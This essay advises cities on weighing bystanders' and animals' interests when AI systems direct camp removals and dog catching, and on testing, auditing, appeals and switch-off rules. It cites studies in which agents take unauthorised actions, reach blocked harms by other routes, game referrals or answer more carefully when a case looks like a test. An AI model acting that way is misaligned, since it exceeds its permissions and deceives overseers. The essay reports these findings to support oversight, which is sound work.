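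The extra reward can take other forms. Suppose several agents will want to play with a doll, and the first has to decide where to leave it. If the first agent considers the average outcome for the others, it puts the doll near most of them. If it considers the worst outcome for any of them, it puts the doll where the farthest agent has the shortest possible walk. If it loses reward for making anyone worse off but gains none for making anyone better off, it also protects the status quo, leaving the doll where it found it because any move would hurt somebody.

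Caring a lot about one party can harm another. In another example, an agent that gives great weight to a neighbour's garden builds a fence, which forces a third agent to take the long way round. A city that gave a very high weight to one park's regular visitors might likewise force wheelchair users to take a longer route.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't explained how to get realistic estimates of what others value, and that different people's rewards may be on different scales. Their agent may also have an incentive never to finish, because the penalty for harming others comes only at the end. For a city, a fixed reporting date would therefore be safer than waiting for the department to declare a case closed.

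### Newer work on bystanders and power

In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) measured what happens to people whom an AI assistant isn't trying to help. They generated 400 small grids, each with a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes for the user. They measured a person's "empowerment" by how much that person's actions affected what happened over the next three steps. They counted the bystander as disempowered if the bystander's empowerment was lower than with an assistant that acted at random.

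The assistant disempowered the bystander in 27% to 96% of the grids, depending on its abilities and objective. The rate was highest when it could freeze the bystander and was trying to infer the user's goal. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated the bystander's movements as interference. When the assistant had the same abilities but aimed to keep the user's options open, the rate was only 27%.

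Some of the harm came from inaction. In one grid the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant never moved the box because the user had no need to go there. A comparison with doing nothing would have shown no harm, but the comparison with a random assistant did, presumably because the random assistant sometimes moved the box.

The researchers then rewarded the assistant for the bystander's empowerment as well as the user's. This increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 grids where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. The user did significantly worse. Yang and colleagues gave both people equal weight but say there is "no ground truth as to who to prioritize".

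Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a way to combine many people's power that limits how far one person's gain can make up for another's loss. If someone can choose among k outcomes for certain, their power is log₂ k. For a group in that position, and with the simplest setting of the formula, total power is

P = −log₂ (1/k₁ + 1/k₂ + …)

The system therefore chooses actions that keep the sum in brackets small. Suppose a man has 4 places to spend the night and a resident has 16 ways to use the street, so the sum is 1/4 + 1/16, or about 0.31. If a sweep leaves the man with 2 places, his part alone is 0.5. The sum would then stay above 0.5 however many options the resident gains, so the system would reject the sweep.

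With this method, the system doesn't have to know what anyone wants, although it still needs a model of how people act when they have a goal. But the measure covers only humans and gives every possible goal equal weight. If the man loses the only lavatory he can use and gains two more benches, he has more options by this measure but may be worse off. The paper works through stylised situations and leaves the experiments to a companion paper.

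### Take the action away

A city can also let the system send outreach workers, order bins and report broken kerbs, but give it no way to order a removal. In the 100-hour example, this sets x at zero, so the best plan is five visits.

Telling an AI agent that it lacks permission isn't enough. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 leading language models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of runs, the agent did something unauthorised, such as contacting the wrong person or doing more than the user had asked. This happened in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The rate was highest for ambiguous tasks, at 38.8%, and an instruction like "deal with the camp by the bus stop" is ambiguous. If the agent has no access to the towing company's booking system, it can't book a tow, however it interprets the instruction.

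Taking away one action doesn't always prevent an AI system from causing the same harm in another way. In the grids that Yang and colleagues tested, an assistant that inferred the user's goal disempowered the bystander 96% of the time when it could freeze people and 58% when it could only move boxes. Even an assistant that could only push the box next to it did so 49% of the time. Similarly, a city system could get a camp cleared by labeling it a fire hazard if another department clears fire hazards.

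Staff will still order some removals, and somebody should sign for each one. The system shouldn't get credit when those removals end complaints. If it does, it may learn to refer camps to the supervisor most likely to approve a sweep.

### What can stand in for a dog's welfare?

Every method except withholding an action needs some estimate of what is good for the dog. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) has an agent estimate others' interests by assuming that they value some of the same things it does. That may work for two robots that both need to recharge, but a program rewarded for closing complaints has little in common with a dog.

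Physical signs are a better start. A city can record whether dogs are underweight, injured or ill, and whether crews returned them to their own streets. Removing the worst-off dogs would improve these figures, as it would the average scores in the Lviv model. The city therefore also has to count every dog that leaves or dies, and should probably set a limit on deaths.

The formula in *Be Considerate* can also include disagreement about what a dog needs. Suppose a vet scores a dog's life at 2 on the street and 6 in a shelter, while the woman who feeds it scores them at 4 and 1. If the city gives both views equal probability, the shelter scores higher, at 3.5 to 3. If it uses a worst-case rule and compares the lowest score for each option, the street scores higher, at 2 to 1. The city may prefer the worst-case rule when the decision is hard to reverse, but that rule favours whichever guardian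 gave the lowest score, so each should have to explain their figures.

At the bus stop, giving even a small weight to the dog's interests could change where the crew goes. With a weight of two complaints for each person, clearing the tents had a net value of 4, compared with 3 for mending the kerb. Suppose the people in the tents feed the dog, and it will go hungry when they leave. If that harm counts for more than one complaint, the crew mends the kerb instead.

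Adding dogs to the formula for human power would be riskier. A dog with 2 options would add 1/2 to the sum, while a resident with 16 options would add only 1/16. A city with thousands of street dogs would be run mostly for them, unless somebody gave each dog a smaller weight.

### When interests conflict

Conflicts are sometimes worse than they need to be because the system has too few options. Suppose the crew can also do clean-ups, taking away rubbish and helping people move their tents off the path. Each clean-up takes 4 hours, ends 6 complaints and forces nobody to leave. If the city withholds removals and counts only complaints, the crew will do 25 clean-ups and end 150 complaints. Callers and wheelchair users both gain, but nobody gets a room. The city would have to value each person housed at more than 6 complaints before outreach became the better use of an hour. A weight of 1, which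 previously produced five visits, would now produce none.

The city could add a second limit requiring the crew to house at least 12 people. The crew would then make 4 visits and 5 clean-ups. Compared with the cap of 32 removals, this ends 10 fewer complaints and houses the same number of people, but moves nobody on.

| Rule | Plan for 100 hours | Complaints ended | Removals | People housed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
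| Complaints only, or a weight below 0.8 | 20 sweeps | 200 | 160 | 0 |
| Product of gains over each side's worst plan | 10 sweeps, 2.5 visits | 130 | 80 | 7.5 |
| At most 32 removals | 4 sweeps, 4 visits | 88 | 32 | 12 |
| A weight above 0.8, or removals withheld | 5 visits | 60 | 0 | 15 |
| Removals withheld, clean-ups allowed, at least 12 people housed | 4 visits, 5 clean-ups | 78 | 0 | 12 |

Other conflicts remain whatever the crew does. If tents fill a narrow pavement and every shelter is full, the city can't keep a path clear for wheelchairs and also guarantee that nobody has to leave without a bed. Software that must meet both requirements will find no permitted plan. Some programs then relax whichever requirement carries the smallest penalty, which here would probably be the one protecting the people in the tents. A safer system would stop and show a named official which two requirements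 conflict. The official could close a lane of traffic to make a path, or pay for four rooms, neither of which was on the crew's list.

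## Test the system before use and keep checking it

Even a good rule about removals depends on software that can tell a home from a parked car, and on staff who follow the rule. A city can check both before it starts using the system. It then has to keep checking, because streets, crews and software change.

### Count the false alarms

Suppose a city scans 10,000 parked vehicles, and people live in 1% of them. The software detects 70% of the lived-in vehicles and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

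| | Somebody lives in it | Nobody lives in it |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 | 495 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 9,405 |

Only about one flag in eight is right. Yet the software classifies almost 95% of the vehicles correctly, so a salesman could truthfully call it 95% accurate. (Software that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate.)

The result also depends on where the company demonstrates its product. On a street with 200 vehicles, 40 of them lived in, the same software would flag 28 vehicles correctly and 8 wrongly. A council that watched this demonstration would see more than three in four flags turn out right, then buy a system whose flags are mostly wrong across the city. The buyer should ask for a test on ordinary streets.

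Having staff look at each picture helps less than one might expect. If reviewers reject 90% of the wrong flags and 10% of the right ones, 63 right flags and about 50 wrong ones remain. That may be accurate enough for an outreach visit, but not for a tow.

The city should then break the errors down by group. Suppose 1,000 of the vehicles that nobody lives in are tradespeople's vans, and the software wrongly flags 250 of them and 245 of the other 8,900. The overall rate is still 5%, but it is 25% for the vans and less than 3% for the other vehicles. Misses can be just as uneven. San Jose's pilot did far worse with lived-in cars than with RVs. For a system that finds rubbish or dangerous buildings, the city should also compare misses between neighbourhoods, because residents of a poor district lose out if the software overlooks their collapsing porches.

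Misses are hard to measure because only 30 of the 9,435 unflagged vehicles are homes. An inspector who checked 300 unflagged vehicles at random would expect to find about one. A quicker test would be to ask outreach workers to find volunteers who live in vehicles, then count how many of those vehicles the software flags. The volunteers should know what the test is for, and the city should delete their locations afterwards.

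### Try it in some districts first

The next step is to run the software for a month without acting on its recommendations. Staff make decisions as usual, then compare them with what the software recommended. If the software would have doubled the number of sweeps, the council can find out before anyone loses a tent because of it.

After that, the city can pair similar districts and randomly choose one from each pair to use the system, much as the researchers in Goa did with their dog sterilisation programme. It should decide beforehand which figures to compare, so that officials can't later pick whichever one improved. These should include removals, people housed, bites, blocked pavements and residents' fear as well as complaints.

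The comparison districts shouldn't border the trial districts. Suppose a trial district and its neighbour have 100 tents each, and sweeps push 20 tents from the trial district into the neighbouring one. The trial district now has 80 and its neighbour 120, so the system appears to have made a difference of 40 tents, although the total is still 200. The city should count tents in the surrounding streets separately.

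A short trial can also miss rare harm. If crews move 200 people and none of them dies or goes to hospital, the true risk of either could still be as high as about 1.5%. When something hasn't happened in n cases, 3 ÷ n gives a rough upper limit with 95% confidence. The city would need a longer trial, or evidence from other cities, before it could call the risk small.

### Review the actions as well as the detections

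If the list goes to a towing company, the 70 correct flags could do more harm than the 495 wrong ones, but a test of detection would count all 70 as successes.

A reviewer should draw a random sample of cases, say 100, and follow each from the first detection to what the crew did. The reviewer should check whether the action was allowed, whether anyone offered a bed and the bed was free, and whether the crew could have cleared the path by moving a tent a few feet. The sample should include cases where the city did nothing, because the system may have ranked a wheelchair user's report about a kerb too low for anyone to read.

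If an AI agent can write letters or book crews, the city should test it on a copy of its systems that can't reach the real ones. Some of the test instructions should be vague, because vague instructions led to the most unauthorised actions in earlier tests of office agents.

### Can a language model decide who needs help most?

Cities may also use general-purpose language models to sort the reports. It is fairly easy to check whether a model sends a mattress report to the sanitation department and a bite report to animal control, but much harder to check its decision about who should get help first. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) tested language models on this kind of decision in homelessness aid.

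The researchers first gave eight models ten pairs of households and asked which household in each pair should get transitional housing, a longer programme with more support than the emergency shelter the other would get. They asked each model about each pair ten times. Given only facts such as income and disability, the models mostly gave the same answer each time they saw a pair, but they favoured the household at higher risk of returning to homelessness in some pairs and the one at lower risk in others. People without expertise had done much the same in an earlier experiment.

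When the models had only a prediction of each household's risk, each became consistent in its choices. Seven favoured the household at lower risk, and GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured the one at higher risk. A city whose policy is to help the most vulnerable first could therefore reverse that policy by changing supplier, without a vote.

The second test used real questionnaires from St Louis, Missouri. Two models compared the households in pairs, and the researchers combined each model's comparisons into a ranking from most to least vulnerable. They ran the process twice with each model. The table gives the correlation between each model's two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

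| Households | Llama | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| 325 single adults | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| 698 families | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| 561 young people | 0.20 | 0.03 |

Each run used a random 40% of the possible pairs, so some disagreement could come from which pairs were drawn. But even in the smallest group, each household had about 130 comparisons, enough for a consistent judge to produce similar rankings. Most of the inconsistency probably came from the models.

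The rankings also had almost no correlation with the vulnerability scores that St Louis was using. This is weaker evidence against the models, because critics say those scores are biased and oversimplify people's needs. More worryingly, unanswered questions were among the strongest influences on the rankings of families and young people. Someone who would rather not tell a stranger about drug use or a head injury could move up or down the list for that reason.

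Pokharel and colleagues used small models (seven or eight billion parameters) for the rankings because they would not send confidential records to an outside company. Today's leading models are far more capable and may be much more consistent. A city that keeps its records on its own computers might still use a small model, so it should test the exact model it intends to run.

### Two checks on a ranking

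A year later, the same team proposed two checks that a city can run without knowing the right answer. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, first look for circles within one run. If a model puts Ana ahead of Ben, Ben ahead of Carla, and Carla ahead of Ana, no ranking can satisfy all three judgements. The coefficient of consistency is

ζ = 1 − (number of circles ÷ largest possible number)

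With 30 households there can be at most 1,120 such circles. If a model produces 280, ζ is 0.75.

The second check compares two runs, using Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Ten households make 45 pairs. If two runs agree on 36 and disagree on 9, τ is 0.6.

The researchers tested three small models on the St Louis records and on emergency-room patients. Llama had the fewest circles in all four datasets. Qwen's answers were the most consistent from one run to the next, but it had the most circles in three of the four datasets. A buyer who ran only one of these checks would choose Llama or Qwen depending on the check.

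A model that ranked people alphabetically would score a perfect 1 on both checks and still be useless. The paper acknowledges that neither check can detect a consistently biased judge. A city should therefore also change details that ought not to matter, such as the order of the cases or a person's race, and see whether the ranking changes. Then it should change details that ought to matter. A report that "the brown dog nipped my son again" should move up the list even if the parent wrote it politely and filed it under noise.

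### Do the models consider animals?

Faunalytics' *Assessing Artificial Intelligence For Animal Welfare Biases* points out that language models learn from what people have written, and that people value some animals far more than others. Kanepajs and colleagues (2025) built AnimalHarmBench to measure how this affects models' answers. It has 1,850 questions taken from Reddit post titles and 2,500 artificial ones that combine 50 kinds of animal with 50 situations. Language models judge whether each answer makes harm to animals more or less likely, and the researchers correct for the judges' tendency to favour their own answers. Scores differed significantly between models, animals and situations.

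A high score shows that a model gives considerate answers, but a city needs to know what the model recommends. According to Faunalytics' article *CompassionBench*, almost any model will say it cares about animals if asked, but this may not affect its advice, and the model may answer the same question differently each time. CompassionBench and a related test, ANIMA, examine models' moral reasoning more closely.

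No general test covers whether a model would send a dog-catching crew to a lane in Lucknow, so a city could write 50 cases together with a vet, a bite victim and someone who feeds strays. Half the cases could describe a dog that has bitten people, and half a dog that somebody merely dislikes. A model would fail if it recommended capture in every case or in none. The cases should look like ordinary reports, because models may answer more carefully than usual when a case looks like a test.

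The companies that make these models also publish how they want them to behave. One goal in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is to prevent the company's models from "causing serious harm to users or others". "Others" must include the man in the tent, but it is unclear whether it includes a dog. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) asks Claude models to consider people outside the conversation and non-human beings whose interests matter morally. A city can quote either document when a model ignores a bystander. But the documents describe what the companies intend, and a city's own instructions can conflict with that, for instance by telling a model to close as many complaints as possible.

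### Follow the person and the dog

Once the system is running, the most useful figures are also the hardest to collect. Suppose crews move 100 people, and six months later outreach workers can find 40 of them, of whom 20 are indoors. An official might report that half are now indoors, but the true figure could be anywhere from 20%, if the 60 missing people are all outside, to 80%, if they are all indoors. The city should publish the number of people it couldn't find along with the result, and treat a rise in that number as a problem in itself.

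Following people also creates a risk, because a list of where they sleep would help anyone planning the next sweep. An organisation with no part in enforcement should hold the list, and people should be able to refuse to be listed without losing an offer of help.

Dogs are easier to track because a crew can photograph them and read a tag or microchip. A city that caught 400 dogs might report that it returned 250, sent 100 to shelters and lost track of 30, and that 20 died. Somebody should visit a random sample of the streets to check that the returned dogs are there. The report should also give the number of people bitten, because a programme that is gentle with dogs but leaves children in danger isn't working.

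### An appeal without an address

Dallas can notify homeowners by letter, but people living in tents can't get mail there. If a city posts 24 hours' notice before removing a tent and takes ten days to decide an appeal, the tent will be gone nine days before the decision. Except in an emergency, an appeal has to stop the removal until the city decides it.

A person should be able to appeal by telling the crew, phoning a number on the notice or asking an outreach worker to appeal for them. The city can identify the case by place and date, so it doesn't need an address or an identity card. It should keep belongings and vehicles safe, without charging for storage, until someone has decided the appeal. That person should work outside the department that ordered the removal and be able to overrule the software.

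A feeder or an independent guardian could appeal on a dog's behalf. No healthy dog should be killed while an appeal is open, but a dog that may have rabies has to go into isolation at once. People the system has failed to help also need the right to appeal. The wheelchair user should be able to challenge the low score given to the broken kerb, and the parent of a bitten child should be able to ask why nobody came.

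A small number of appeals doesn't prove that people are satisfied. If crews moved 600 people and three appealed, most may never have heard that they could appeal. The city can check this by having outreach workers ask people after a clearance whether they knew how to appeal.

### Decide in advance when to switch it off

The council should decide in advance when a system must be switched off, because by the time it causes trouble, the city has paid for it and staff depend on it. If a death is linked to a removal that the system recommended, the city should pause those recommendations immediately. For other failures, the council should set a numerical threshold for switching the system off.

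Suppose the city expects one removal in 100 to break its rules, reviews 100 removals a month and stops the system if it finds four or more violations. If the true rate is still 1%, chance alone will trigger a stop in about 2% of months, or once every four or five years. If the rate has risen to 5%, the monthly review will catch it about three-quarters of the time. A threshold of two would catch more problems, but it would also stop a sound system in about a quarter of months, and staff would soon learn to ignore the warnings.

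Someone whose own results don't depend on the system should have the power to stop it. The contract shouldn't penalise the city for stopping it, and staff should practise working for a day without the software. They may not need to switch off everything, since the part that recommends sweeps can stop while reports of broken kerbs and dangerous dogs still reach a person. The city should also repeat its tests whenever the supplier changes the model, because the old results may not apply to the new version.

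### What the law requires

European Union law will require some of this work. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* requires public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most kinds of high-risk AI system, and to update the assessment when circumstances change. They must identify "the categories of natural persons and groups likely to be affected", the harm those people risk, how humans will oversee the system, and what will happen if things go wrong, including how people can complain. This covers the man in the tent, although he never uses the system, but not the dog.

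The duty to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment starts on 2 December 2027, and the public can comment on the draft questionnaire for it until 15 January 2027 (European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). The rules for these systems were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them (Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026)). EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a critique by a group of rights organisations, says that public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030. A city that buys a system just before the 2027 date might therefore use it for more than two years without an assessment.

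The Act may not cover a tent detector. Its list of high-risk uses includes deciding who is eligible for public benefits and services, and setting priorities for emergency calls. The list probably covers software that ranks people for housing, but it doesn't mention litter, tents or stray animals.

The amendment also lets a public body refer to its data protection assessment instead of repeating the relevant parts, which saves paperwork when the two assessments overlap. EDRi worries that some bodies will treat the data protection assessment as enough, although AI can harm people without using personal data. A photograph of a tent with every face blurred may raise few privacy concerns, but the owner could still lose the tent because of it.

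Cities will also have little official guidance on how to test. By October 2026, only one of the technical standards for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covers how suppliers manage quality (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025). Until the others are published, a city has to write its own tests into the contract.

Animals appear in the EU's guidance for companies that make the most advanced general-purpose AI models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) includes non-human welfare among the examples of what a company may consider when it looks for large-scale risks. The code is voluntary, as the Future of Life Institute notes, and applies to the company that makes the model, not to a city that uses it to send out a dog-catching crew.

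Local rules can fill some of these gaps. San Jose reviews AI systems that its departments want to use and publishes a register of them. Its principles call for evaluating the systems' impact on the public. The public includes people who don't use the systems, but the principles don't cover animals.

| Document | Who has to follow it | People who are not users | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies and some companies using certain high-risk systems | Yes | No |
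| EU code of practice | Model makers that sign it | Yes, through risks to society | Yes, as an example of what to consider |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | OpenAI's models | Yes, as "others" | Unclear from that goal |
| Anthropic's constitution | Claude models | Yes | Yes |
| San Jose's AI rules | City departments | Yes, as members of the public | Not specifically |

### Would an incident report count a cat?

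In October 2025 a driverless Waymo car in San Francisco killed KitKat, a cat who lived at a corner shop. Many people heard about it because the neighbours knew and loved him. A stray that nobody knew could have died the same way without anyone reporting it.

If an incident form covers only injured people and damaged property, KitKat might count as the shop's property, and a stray wouldn't count at all. A better form would record any animal hurt or killed, whether or not it has an owner, along with what the system had detected and what it did next. Human drivers kill cats too, usually without filing a report, so we can't tell whether driverless cars are more or less dangerous to cats unless somebody counts the deaths caused by each and divides by the miles driven.

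City systems need the same line on their forms. If a dog dies of heat in a van on the way to a shelter, the death should go into the incident log, with the name of the official who has to explain it, even if the software found the right dog and the crew closed the complaint on time.
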